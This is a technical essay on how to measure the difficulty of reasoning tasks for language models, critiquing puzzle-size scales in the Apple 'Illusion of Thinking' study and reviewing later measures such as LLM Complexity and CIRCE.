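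On Freeborn's account, the answer is a partial yes at best. A program of a few lines that generates every solution is the sort of compact description he has in mind, but the system must also be able to derive moves from it, and this one managed 39. The model might also have memorised the program. One way to test this is to let disks move only between neighbouring pegs, which makes the standard program wrong. A model that writes a correct program for the new rule has done more than recall the old one.

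## Measuring complexity within one task

If disks can move only between neighbouring pegs, the shortest solution to the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi grows from 255 moves to 6,560. The largest disk now needs two moves, through the middle peg, and the smaller disks have to travel from one end peg to the other before, between and after those moves. The number of moves for N disks is therefore M(N) = 3M(N − 1) + 2, or 3^N − 1. A chart with the number of disks on its horizontal axis would show the two versions as equally complex, because both have 8 disks.

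N measures only the size of an instance. The difficulty may come from the length of the solution, the number of possible wrong moves, the amount of information a solver must track, or the scarcity of solutions. These don't always increase together, even within one task.

### Size, moves and search

As disks are added to the ordinary Tower of Hanoi, the length of the solution and the number of positions grow at different rates, while the number of choices at each turn stays the same.

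| | 5 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in the shortest solution | 31 | 255 | 1,023 |
| Legal positions | 243 | 6,561 | 59,049 |
| Legal moves from any position | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

Compositional depth, the first row, counts the chances to make a mistake, so it is the right value for T in a p^T calculation, but it ignores how hard each move is to find. The size of the search space, the second row, greatly affects how hard the task is for a solver that explores positions blindly, but has no effect for one that knows the procedure.

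The number of options at each step, called the branching factor, depends on the solver too. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to the Apple study that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, gives the Tower of Hanoi a branching factor of 1. The rules allow two or three moves, but a player who knows the procedure has only one to consider. A tester who reports a branching factor should say whether it counts all legal moves or only those that such a player would consider.

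In Checker Jumping, the work can far exceed the depth. Checkers can't move backwards, so one wrong slide can make the puzzle unsolvable, whereas a Hanoi player can reach the goal from any legal position. At every size there are only two solutions, one that starts with a red checker and its mirror image, and a solver that doesn't know the pattern has to search for it.

This affects the experiment in which Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the algorithm and saw no improvement. They expected that the models would only have to execute the given steps. Their Hanoi pseudocode produces each move directly, but their Checker Jumping pseudocode tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it faithfully would still have had to search. The Hanoi half of the experiment is therefore much better evidence about how well models execute a given algorithm.

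Sometimes the size parameter doesn't control the depth. Utsho and colleagues set the difficulty of a Rubik's Cube by the number of turns used to scramble it. Turns can cancel out, and every position of the standard cube can be solved in 20 turns or fewer, so adding more scrambling turns eventually stops lengthening the shortest solution.

In the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and Blocks World, the Apple team also used a fixed pattern for each size, so all 25 samples at a given N were attempts at the same instance. The samples show how much a model's results vary from run to run, but not how much difficulty varies between instances of the same size. Depth and search space also rise whenever N does, so the curves combine their effects. A tester could separate these effects in the Tower of Hanoi by keeping the number of disks at 10 and starting from positions at different distances from the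 goal.

### The graph of a calculation

Many tasks have no list of moves to count. For these, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) represents the calculation as a graph. Each value the algorithm handles is a node, with arrows from the values used to compute it.

Long multiplication of 7 × 49 starts with three inputs, 7, 4 and 9. The algorithm computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. It then computes 7 × 4 = 28, adds the carried 6 to get 34, and joins 34 and 3 to make 343. Including the inputs, the calculation has nine values.

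Reasoning depth is the length of the longest chain of steps from an input to the answer. Here it is 4, running from 9 through 63, 6 and 34 to 343. Reasoning width is meant to measure how many values a solver has to hold at once, and is based on the most common distance of values from the inputs. Average parallelism is the number of values divided by the depth, or 9/4 = 2.25. Width and average parallelism would distinguish two instances with equally long chains when one requires keeping track of far more values.

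The graph depends on the algorithm used to solve the problem, though. Computing 7 × 49 by adding seven 49s one at a time takes six successive additions, so the graph has a depth of 6 and almost no width. Dziri and colleagues base their graphs on long multiplication but acknowledge that the task has other algorithms. If a model uses one of those, the long multiplication graph doesn't describe the model's computation.

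They tested multiplication, logic-grid puzzles about who lives in which house, and a task of picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit products right, and ChatGPT got 55 percent. Accuracy fell towards zero as either problem size or average parallelism rose. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed on problems with deeper or wider computation graphs, even when the training examples wrote out every step. These results are now out of date, since later reasoning models multiply far longer numbers.

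The graph is most useful for showing where a calculation went wrong. A node can contain a fresh mistake, follow correctly from an earlier wrong value, or hold the right value after a wrong computation. In multiplications of four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data, 82.3 percent of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. A score based only on final answers would have counted all of these as successes at long multiplication.

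Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen before. The pieces behind correct answers appeared in the training data more often than the pieces behind wrong ones. This is a correlation, and the team could not check what produced it because they had no access to the models' internals.

They also argue mathematically that long calculations must fail. Let s_n be the chance of being right after n steps, ε the chance of an error at each step, and c the chance that a wrong value is corrected by luck. Then s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c)s_{n−1} + c, and as n grows, the bound approaches c/(c + ε). With ε at 1 percent and c at 0.1 percent, the limit is about 9 percent.

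The argument is sound, but it isn't specific to transformers. As Dziri and colleagues note, it covers anything that estimates the steps of a reasoning task, so it applies equally to a clerk with the same error rate. It also sets no minimum for ε. A solver that checks its work recovers from mistakes more often than it would by luck. If it is as likely to correct a mistake as to make one, so that c equals ε, the bound rises to 50 percent.

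### What the prompt asks for

Computer scientists usually classify problems by worst-case complexity, which is how the work needed for the hardest instances grows with size. Small changes to a problem can greatly change its worst-case complexity. In satisfiability, for example, the task is to decide whether every clause in a list can hold at once, where each clause contains a few alternatives and holds if at least one of them is true. A program can decide this in time proportional to the length of the formula when each clause has two alternatives (2-SAT), but the problem is NP-hard when each has three (3-SAT).

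The same thing can happen when only the instructions change. The first version of the Apple study asked models to find "the minimum sequence of moves" in Blocks World. In the classic puzzle, where the table has room for every block, finding some valid plan is easy. The solver puts every misplaced block on the table and then builds the goal from the bottom up. Each misplaced block has to move at least once and never moves more than twice, so the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest. Slaney and Thiebaux showed in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* that methods with this guarantee run in time proportional to the number of blocks. Their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second.

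Finding the shortest plan in Blocks World is NP-hard. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* proves this even for problems that specify the goal completely, as Apple's did. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* traces the difficulty to "deadlocks", in which blocks obstruct each other in a circle. The solver has to move one of them aside temporarily, and the hard part is choosing which. Without deadlocks, a simple method finds the shortest plan in time at most proportional to the cube of the problem size. Apple's version has only three stacks and no open table, but even with limited space, finding some plan is easy and finding the shortest is NP-hard.

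The original Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest plan, but Apple's simulator accepted any valid plan. Lawsen objects that a model following the prompt would have been working on a harder problem than the one being scored, perhaps spending its effort on proving that a plan was the shortest. Shojaee and colleagues removed the word "minimum" from the prompt in their revision, so the instructions now match the scoring.

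The mismatch was a flaw, but it is less clear that it affected the scores. NP-hardness describes the worst cases among all Blocks World problems, while Apple used one regular pattern per size, in which the model had to interleave two alphabetical stacks. The shortest plan for such a regular pattern may follow a simple recipe. Lawsen didn't test the effect directly by running the puzzle with and without the word "minimum". The original Checker Jumping prompt also asked for the minimum, but this made no difference because every solution has the same length.

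Complexity classes help explain low scores. *On the Complexity of Planning* asks whether a domain in which every planning program does badly is intrinsically hard, or whether the programs are all bad. A proof that a known algorithm can solve the task easily suggests that the programs are bad. A proof of NP-hardness is weaker evidence that the domain is the problem, because the instances in the test may still be easy.

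### River Crossing

The most serious error in the original Apple study came from increasing N in the River Crossing puzzle without checking what else had to change. In this puzzle, N pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a boat that holds k people. The team set k to 2 for two or three pairs and to 3 for larger numbers. The first version of the study included instances with six or more pairs, which have no solution when the boat holds only three people.

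Once there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, because otherwise the actor would be on a bank with someone else's agent. Each bank therefore holds complete pairs, and a boat for two or three people can carry only one complete pair at a time.

At most k pairs can be across at this stage, when k agents row over to join k actors already there. To bring the boat back, either all the agents return, which undoes the progress, or one pair does, leaving k − 1 pairs on the far bank. Ferrying single pairs from here makes no progress, since a pair must come back after each crossing. The remaining N − (k − 1) agents must therefore all cross together, leaving their actors behind. They must fit in the boat, so N − (k − 1) ≤ k, or N ≤ 2k − 1. A boat for two can get at most three pairs across, and a boat for three at most five. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and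 one can return, so any number of pairs can get across.

*River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) proves the result by listing the positions a solver can reach. It uses the simpler missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, which tracks only how many people of each kind are on each bank. Any solution to the puzzle with named pairs also solves the simpler one if we ignore the names, so if the simpler puzzle is impossible, the one with named pairs is too. With six pairs and a boat for three, the solver can reach only 17 positions, and the goal isn't among them. A short search program would have shown that the puzzle is impossible before any model was tested on it.

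Lawsen pointed out the mistake within days of the Apple study. The scoring rule counted every run on an impossible instance as a failure, since no list of moves could pass, even if the model correctly said there was no solution.

In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues restrict River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and call larger instances "less suitable", but do not say they are impossible. They note that the models were already failing at three pairs, where the solution has 11 moves and the first wrong move came as early as move 4. This is a fair defence of the narrower finding, because three pairs can cross in a boat for two. But by dropping the larger sizes, they implicitly concede that failures there were not evidence about the models.

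The remaining scale has four points, N = 2 to 5, and the boat's capacity rises from two to three between N = 3 and N = 4. The puzzle can be solved for at most three pairs with a boat for two, and at most five with a boat for three, so N = 3 may be a tighter problem than N = 4. The decline therefore can't be attributed to the number of pairs alone.

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran the puzzle using only solvable instances (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*). They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each combination of pairs and boat size.

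| Pairs (N) | Boat (k) | Solvable? | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Little difficulty |
| 3 | 2 | Yes, the most for this boat | Little difficulty |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | Among the two hardest settings |
| 5 | 3 | Yes, the most for this boat | Lowest success, most tokens |
| 6 or more | 3 | No | Not tested |
| 100 | 4 | Yes | Solved reliably |

So for this model, a larger N doesn't always mean a harder instance. The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because it requires no search. The solver can repeat one routine, taking two pairs over and bringing one back, and finish in 197 crossings. The rerun used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wasn't among the models Apple tested, so it doesn't show how those models would have done on the same instances.

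Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think four and five pairs were hard because few sequences of moves lead to a solution. This is plausible, but they wrongly describe instances with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having a broader range of solutions, when by their own rule those instances have none. The scarcity of solutions also doesn't explain why three pairs in a boat for two caused so little trouble. Familiarity might explain it, since that is Alcuin's puzzle, but then it would be odd that the models Apple tested failed on it, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest only that examples with larger N are rare on the web.

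Counting solutions would help test the idea. *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (2022) gives an algebraic method for counting the shortest solutions without listing them. But the tester has to decide which solutions count as different. Efimova finds 486 shortest solutions for three pairs, but only 4 in the version that doesn't distinguish between individuals.

### The peak of difficulty in 3-SAT

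Random 3-SAT is the best-studied case of a problem that gets harder and then easier as constraints are added. An instance has n variables and m clauses. Each clause lists three variables with a value for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them has its listed value. A clause therefore rules out one in eight assignments, and a random assignment satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m.

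With 10 variables there are 1,024 assignments. On average, about 71 of them satisfy a formula with 20 clauses and about 3 satisfy one with 43. With 80 clauses the average is 0.02, so nearly every formula has no solution.

A typical solver sets one variable at a time and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. With few clauses, it soon finds one of the many solutions. With many clauses, almost any choice leads quickly to a contradiction, so the solver can soon prove there is no solution. In between, there are few solutions or none, and a wrong choice may not cause a contradiction until much later. The work peaks where about half of all formulas are satisfiable, which for large formulas is at about 4.27 clauses per variable, although estimates vary slightly.

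If a test draws its formulas from the whole range of ratios, most of the formulas will be easy, and a model can often guess the answer from the number of clauses. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025), which studies similar problems written as English sentences, therefore recommends drawing problems from the narrow range where satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones are about equally common.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, looked for the peak in language models. They used about 5,000 formulas with up to 10 variables, each rewritten as the problem of choosing a menu to suit everyone at a table. When the models had to produce a working menu or report that none existed, most did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10 percent in the hard region. DeepSeek R1 was more accurate in the hard region than the other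 models were in the easy ones.

For the other models, accuracy also rose with the satisfiability ratio, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on it. This ratio is the share of all assignments that satisfy a formula, so it is a useful measure of how tightly the formula is constrained. Hazra and colleagues conclude that hardness in this sense explains the models' failures better than size or depth alone.

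The dip could also occur because shortcuts stop working in the hard region, even if the model never searches, a possibility the paper partly acknowledges. It defines the hard region as the range of ratios where some formulas are satisfiable and some aren't. Outside that range, a model can get the yes-or-no part right from the formula's length, and when there are many solutions, a guess at the menu also has a fair chance of being right. R1's traces are some evidence of real search, since they show it trying values, reaching contradictions and backtracking.

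Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on larger formulas with 75 variables and found no such dip. Most models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so their accuracy was close to 100 percent at 3.5 clauses per variable, where almost every formula is satisfiable, and close to zero at 5 and above, where almost none is. A program that always prints "satisfiable" would show the same apparent collapse.

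To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one made by a small edit, such as reversing one variable in one clause. A model scores only if it gets both right, so always answering "satisfiable" scores zero and tossing a coin scores 25 percent. The researchers kept the ratio between about 3.5 and 4 and varied the number of variables, which makes this a cleaner test of size than most. GPT-5 got 79 percent of the pairs right with 25 variables and 35 percent with 50, although only about a fifth of the runs with 50 variables finished in time. It still did well with 50 variables on 2-SAT, which, unlike 3-SAT, isn't hard in the worst case. That suggests the number of variables wasn't the main obstacle.

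Physicists call a sudden change of this kind a phase transition, and papers on language models now use the term for almost any steep fall in accuracy. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) uses it for what happens when a model has to satisfy more and more instructions in one answer. The chance of satisfying all of them is the product of the individual chances, as in the p^T rule. 3-SAT eventually becomes easier again as constraints are added, but nothing in this product makes the instruction task do the same.

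A peak in difficulty also makes it harder to define a threshold automatically. Utsho and colleagues define the point of collapse as the complexity at which accuracy changes most steeply, and they include the ratio of clauses to variables among their complexity parameters. If accuracy dips and then recovers as that ratio increases, their formula could mark the recovery as the collapse, because it ignores the direction of the change.

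### Checks before using a size parameter

Most of these problems are cheap to find before a study begins:

- Run an exact solver on every instance. Record whether a solution exists and how long the shortest one is, and if any impossible instances stay in, accept "no solution" as the right answer.
- List everything that changes along with N, such as the boat, the number of stacks or the length of the prompt. Where possible, change one thing at a time.
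- Use several different instances at each size, and report how much scores vary between them.
- Make the prompt and the scoring ask for the same thing. If the prompt asks for the shortest solution, a longer one should not pass.
- Score a trivial strategy, such as always answering "yes", on the same instances. If its accuracy falls in the same way as the model's, the curve says little about the model.
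- Test some sizes beyond the first failure. If accuracy recovers, N was not measuring difficulty.

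## Measuring complexity across tasks

In the Apple study, accuracy fell within each puzzle as the number of moves rose, but the number of moves did not predict accuracy across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues report that models had over 50 percent accuracy on Tower of Hanoi instances that take about 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing and Checker Jumping instances that take about ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but couldn't get three pairs across the river, which takes 11. Testers therefore can't infer how a model will do at 100 moves on one task from how it does at 100 moves on another.

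### Why eleven moves can be harder than a hundred

Shojaee and colleagues argue that the gap between River Crossing and the Tower of Hanoi isn't explained by River Crossing's greater number of choices per move, because it has far fewer sequences to search at the sizes where the models fail. With six people and a boat for two, there are at most 21 possible boatloads, so 11 crossings allow at most about 350 trillion sequences. Eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi take 255 moves with at least two options each, which allows more than 10^76 sequences. But the number of sequences matters only to a solver that doesn't know the procedure.

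Shojaee and colleagues suggest, as a likely reason, that the models' training data included few of the larger River Crossing puzzles, which are probably scarce on the web. They couldn't test this because the companies don't publish their training data.

Lawsen attributes the gap to the work each move requires, which is small in the Tower of Hanoi however many disks there are. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé report measurements that support part of this explanation. They gave models the winning strategy for two of Apple's puzzles and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8 percent on any move. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same trouble with 15 of each colour.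 One move with a 60 percent error rate caps the chance of a perfect solution at 40 percent, even if the model gets every other move right. Counting moves doesn't capture this, because it gives every move the same weight.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026) tests exposure more directly by training two much smaller transformers on correct solutions to all four Apple puzzles. The data for sizes 1 to 7 included 549 Blocks World puzzles and 630 River Crossing puzzles, and the team held out a fifth of them for testing. The best model solved 97 percent of the held-out Blocks World puzzles and none of the River Crossing ones. Exposure to the two was similar, so something in the puzzles themselves must matter too. Mannem and colleagues point out that a legal Blocks World move depends only on the tops of the stacks, while a River Crossing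 move depends on where everyone is standing.

Their explanation of the Tower of Hanoi results is less convincing. The best model solved only the one-disk puzzle, which they attribute to the solution's length growing exponentially with the number of disks. But the models already failed with two disks, where the solution takes three moves. A more likely cause is that the data contained only 42 Hanoi puzzles.

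Which puzzles are hardest also depends on the model. These small transformers failed almost completely on the Tower of Hanoi, where the models Apple tested made their longest runs of correct moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reversed Apple's order. It solved River Crossing with 100 pairs, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it failed the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks, even when they asked for only a few moves per prompt.

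### What "high complexity" can mean

Shojaee and colleagues accept most of this. They write that nobody can tell which problem is harder for a model by comparing the problems' computational complexity without also knowing the training data. They say they use their measure mostly to track behaviour within each puzzle.

*The Illusion of Thinking* presents its main finding as one about complexity in general. Its three regimes rest partly on results averaged over all four puzzles at "low", "medium" and "high" complexity, with both reasoning and non-reasoning models collapsing at "high". If "high" means many moves, the finding is false, because the models managed 100 moves in one puzzle and failed at 11 in another. If it means the sizes at which the models fail, the finding is true by definition. The results show only that, for each puzzle separately, accuracy falls to zero at some size.

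Later studies have kept a separate scale for each task. Utsho and colleagues count disks in one puzzle and clauses per variable in another, so a threshold of nine disks cannot be averaged with one of four clauses per variable. *XLGoBench* (2026), which uses algorithmic puzzles to compare how well models work in different languages, also fits its scales to the model. For the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it added easier levels to some puzzles so that the accuracy curve would start at 100 percent. This is sensible for comparing languages on one puzzle, but it makes the top of the scale mean something different for each model.

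### LLM Complexity

One way to get a common unit is to count what the model spends. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, propose a score based on how many tokens of reasoning a model needs before its answers become accurate. They compute it in five steps:

1. Have the model write one long reasoning trace of up to 16,000 tokens for each instance. If it stops early, tell it to go back over its work and continue.
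2. Cut the trace at a series of budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, and ask for an answer based on each shortened trace.
3. Plot accuracy against the budget, on a logarithmic scale.
4. Measure the area under that curve and divide it by the width of the scale, log 16,000 − log 1,000, which gives a number between 0 and 1.
5. Subtract this number from 1. The result is the LLM Complexity of the task at that size.

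Take three imaginary tasks and five budgets, each double the one before.

| Reasoning tokens | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| **LLM Complexity** | **0.25** | **0.75** | **0.75** |

Every doubling of the budget has the same width on a logarithmic scale, so the area is the mean of the average accuracies over the four intervals between budgets. For task A, these averages are 25, 75, 100 and 100 percent. Their mean is 75 percent, which gives a complexity of 0.25.

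Tasks B and C get the same score, but the model solves task B every time if it has enough tokens, while on task C it gets only one answer in four right, however many tokens it has. Because the score alone doesn't show whether a model can do a task at all, the curve should appear next to it. The score also doesn't distinguish among the easiest tasks or among the hardest. Every task that the model always solves within 1,000 tokens scores 0, and every task that it never solves within 16,000 tokens scores 1.

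### Token use and time complexity

Wu and colleagues applied the score to 12 standard algorithmic tasks, with lists of 10 to 100 items and 32 instances at each size. The tasks ranged from sorting to subset sum, which involves finding numbers in a list that add up to a target. They used five models with openly available weights, because the method requires the complete reasoning trace and most companies show only part of it. Two models came from Nvidia's Nemotron family, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

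If tokens are a model's units of work, tasks that take a computer longer should take a model more tokens. Wu and colleagues tested this simpler idea first. They ranked the tasks by worst-case running time and by tokens used, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was between 0.01 and 0.21 for the five models.

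Models used about 2,000 tokens on average to find four numbers that add up to a target, and about 5,500 to sort a list, even though sorting has a much lower worst-case running time. A model that sorts has to write out the whole list, while one that looks for four numbers can stop as soon as it finds them. When no four numbers matched the target and the task was to find the four whose sum came closest, the average rose to about 10,900 tokens, though the worst-case running time is the same. A model can recognise an exact match without checking other combinations, but it can't be sure that a sum is the closest until it has ruled out the others.

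Wu and colleagues take the weak correlation as a sign that language models and ordinary computers diverge fundamentally, but the comparison is too loose to support this. Worst-case running time describes the hardest instances, while the test instances were generated at random. A list of 100 numbers contains about 3.9 million groups of four. If the numbers stay below 200, as in the sample prompt, each group's sum is below 800, so a typical target has thousands of solutions and an ordinary program would also find one quickly.

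The labels are inconsistent too. Subset sum is a special case of the knapsack problem, in which the solver packs the most valuable items under a weight limit. Both are NP-hard, and both have a method that is fast when the numbers are small. Wu and colleagues rank subset sum by its exponential worst case but knapsack by the fast method. Knapsack used more tokens than any other task, so treating the two alike would raise the correlation, although it would probably stay weak.

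### How far models agree about difficulty

A score computed from one model's behaviour could still describe the task if other models gave similar scores. Wu and colleagues test this with Kendall's correlation, which is based on how often two models put a pair of items in the same order. The correlation averaged 0.664 across pairs of models. Ignoring ties, this means two models agreed on the order of about 83 percent of item pairs on average.

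For these 12 tasks, counting tokens worked almost as well as cutting the traces and computing areas. Ranking the tasks by how much each model wrote gave an average of 0.650, which means between 82 and 83 percent of the pairs were ordered correctly. On Spearman's correlation, length was slightly ahead, at 0.836 against 0.834.

The method is more useful when the prompt or the tasks change. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that told the models not to explain their reasoning. Agreement on length fell to 0.491, while agreement on LLM Complexity was 0.785. The length of a model's answer depends heavily on its instructions, and the score corrects for some of that. Agreement on the score was also much higher on RuleArena, a set of problems about baggage fees, basketball transfers and taxes, at 0.877 against 0.589 for length. However, that comparison covers only nine tasks, from three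 topics at three difficulty levels each, so some of the agreement may come from the levels.

Agreement was also higher within a family of models than across families. It was 0.782 between the two gpt-oss models, but 0.549 between the smaller Nemotron and the smaller gpt-oss. A tester who tries a measure only on several models from one company will overestimate how widely it applies.

On 200 mathematics problems from a collection called DeepMath, Wu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the score and the existing difficulty labels (−0.11 to 0.00). The scores weren't just noise, because the models agreed with one another moderately well, at around 0.5. The paper's abstract calls such labels "human-annotated", but its main text says that GPT-4o assigned them, following guidelines for rating competition problems. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) sorts measures of difficulty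 partly by whether they come from people or from models. These labels mix the two, because they are one model's estimate of what people find hard. The result therefore can't show that models and people find different problems difficult.

Direct comparisons of models with people give mixed results. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites earlier work on seven kinds of reasoning task, including arithmetic and syllogisms. In that work, models wrote longer traces on the problems that took people longer, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.89. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how models and people judge invented words, found a positive relation for o4-mini but no general correspondence across models. A tester can't assume that a puzzle people find hard will be hard for a model, or the reverse.

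### Predicting failure from a problem's constraints

LLM Complexity can be measured only after a model has worked through the task. In *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure*, Hong, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict difficulty from the problem itself. They define a problem's complexity as the chance that a given model answers it correctly under fixed settings, with a lower chance meaning a more complex problem. They estimate this chance by asking the model the same question ten times.

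The CIRCE method represents each problem as a graph. One example is a school maths question about buying 850 kilograms of coal in 50-kilogram bags at 18 dollars each. A language model first lists the unknowns and the relations between them, without solving anything. The unknowns are the weight W, the number of bags B and the cost C, and the relations are W = 850, 50B = W and C = 18B. An ordinary program then turns the list into a graph that links each relation to the unknowns it contains and marks the unknown the question asks for. The coal problem becomes a short chain from W to B to C.

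CIRCE then turns the graph into numbers. One version uses 41 hand-picked features, such as the number of links and loops. Another feeds the graph to a neural network that combines information from neighbouring points. A small statistical model learns from about 160 problems how these numbers relate to a particular language model's success rate.

Two questions about a golf tournament show why the shape of the graph matters. Both give the same six clues about seven players, and one clue states who finished last. The first question asks who finished last, and the second asks who finished second to last. Forty of the 41 features are identical, but Qwen3.5-9B answered the first question correctly ten times out of ten and never answered the second correctly. The network version predicted success rates of 80 and 28 percent. The hand-picked features gave 37 and 50 percent, wrongly predicting that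 the second question would be easier. The number of players and the number of clues could not have distinguished the questions, and neither could the ratio of clauses to variables, which locates the hard formulas in 3-SAT.

Hong and colleagues tested CIRCE on seven benchmarks and four recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Their main measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a correct answer and a wrong answer picked at random, AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the higher success rate to the problem with the correct answer, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5.

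Suppose there are two problems, and the model gets the first right 8 times in 10 and the second 2 times in 10. A predictor that rates the first problem higher has the order right. There are 10 correct and 10 wrong answers in all, which makes 100 pairs:

| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | Second problem | 64 | 64 |
| First problem | First problem | 16 | 8 |
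| Second problem | Second problem | 16 | 8 |
| Second problem | First problem | 4 | 0 |

The AUROC is 80/100, or 0.80. No predictor could do better on these two problems, because both answers in a pair sometimes come from the same problem. The highest possible AUROC is therefore below 1 whenever a model's answers to a problem vary.

CIRCE raised the average AUROC from 0.691, for the best earlier method, to 0.730, so it ordered about four more pairs in every hundred correctly. The graph seems to be responsible for this modest gain, because an untrained network with random weights already reached 0.727. Asking the model beforehand how likely it was to succeed did worse than either.

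*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces ADeLe, the most direct attempt at a scale that works across tasks. A language model rates each question on 18 scales for the knowledge and abilities needed to answer it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version covers 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Because every task is rated on the same scales, a given rating for logical reasoning should mean the same in a law question as in a puzzle. Before using ADeLe to study puzzle size, researchers would need to check that a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks is rated as more demanding than one with five.

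Hong and colleagues fitted a separate predictor for each combination of benchmark and model, so they compared CIRCE with ADeLe only within individual benchmarks, where ADeLe's shared scales are of little use. They leave open whether a predictor fitted on one benchmark works on another. CIRCE's better score therefore doesn't show that it is a better common scale. The seven benchmarks also include no puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, in which each move changes the position and the rules stay the same as the solution gets longer.

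### Whether complexity belongs to the task or the model

The number of moves and the constraint graph depend only on the task, while success rates and token use also depend on the solver. Hong and colleagues' results show how much the solver matters. Two of their benchmarks are logic-grid puzzles and the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to find a route that visits every point of a network exactly once.

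| Model | Logic-grid puzzles | Hamiltonian paths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95% | 87% |
| Inkling | 49% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38% | 96% |

The logic-grid puzzles are easier than the other benchmark for the Qwen model but much harder for the other models, so no single number for each benchmark could predict all three rows. *LEAD* found the same thing on a smaller scale. The Checker Jumping moves that one model failed on were largely different from those that another failed on.

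Settings also matter, so Hong and colleagues include them in their definition. All three models in the table ran at a "low" reasoning setting, which may not mean the same amount of reasoning for each. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, the team turned reasoning off and limited the Qwen models to 128 tokens per answer to keep the scores from all being near the maximum. These limits made the questions hard enough that Qwen3.8-27B scored 45 percent.

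In the Apple study, changing the temperature similarly shifted DeepSeek R1's Blocks World threshold, from 30 blocks with the usual random sampling to only 4 at a temperature of zero. The lower threshold may come from one wrong answer, because there was only one instance per size and runs at temperature zero hardly vary.

CIRCE's predictions therefore depend on the problem, the model and the settings, although the graph it starts from depends only on the problem. LLM Complexity also depends on both the problem and the model when a tester computes it for a single model. Averaging it over several models brings it closer to a measure of the task itself, but only to the extent that those models agree, and models from different companies agree less than models from the same company.

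A tester can still compare two puzzles by matching success rates. Suppose a model solves Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves, in 40 percent of its attempts. The tester then varies how far the Tower of Hanoi starts from its goal until the same model, under the same settings, also succeeds 40 percent of the time. If that happens at 150 moves, then 24 checker moves are as hard as 150 disk moves for this model. Repeating the test on models from other companies shows whether the ratio holds. If every model needs many more disk moves than checker moves to reach the same success rate, the tester can call Checker Jumping harder per move. If the order reverses from one model to the next, the tester can only say which puzzle is harder for a particular model.

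## Choosing how the problem is written

A model's success rate on a puzzle also depends on how the tester writes the puzzle. The tester can present the disks of the Tower of Hanoi as numbers, letters or monsters, and give the rules in plain English or code. A model that fails on an isomorph, the same problem in other words or symbols, may have learned only one familiar version. But some versions are harder for people as well as for models, so a lower score alone doesn't prove that the model learned only the familiar one.

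### Running time and the length of the input

Computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input, which is the number of symbols needed to write the instance down. A problem's complexity class can therefore depend on the notation, and subset sum is the standard example.

Suppose the question is whether some of the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 add up to a target of 14. A simple method goes through the list and records every total it can reach. It starts with 0. The 3 adds a total of 3, the 5 adds 5 and 8, and the 6 adds 6, 9, 11 and 14, so the answer is yes. The method can ignore totals above the target, so with n numbers and a target of T it takes roughly n × T steps.

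| Target | Length in binary | Length in unary | Steps with 20 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 digits | 1,000 marks | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 digits | 1,000,000 marks | 20,000,000 |

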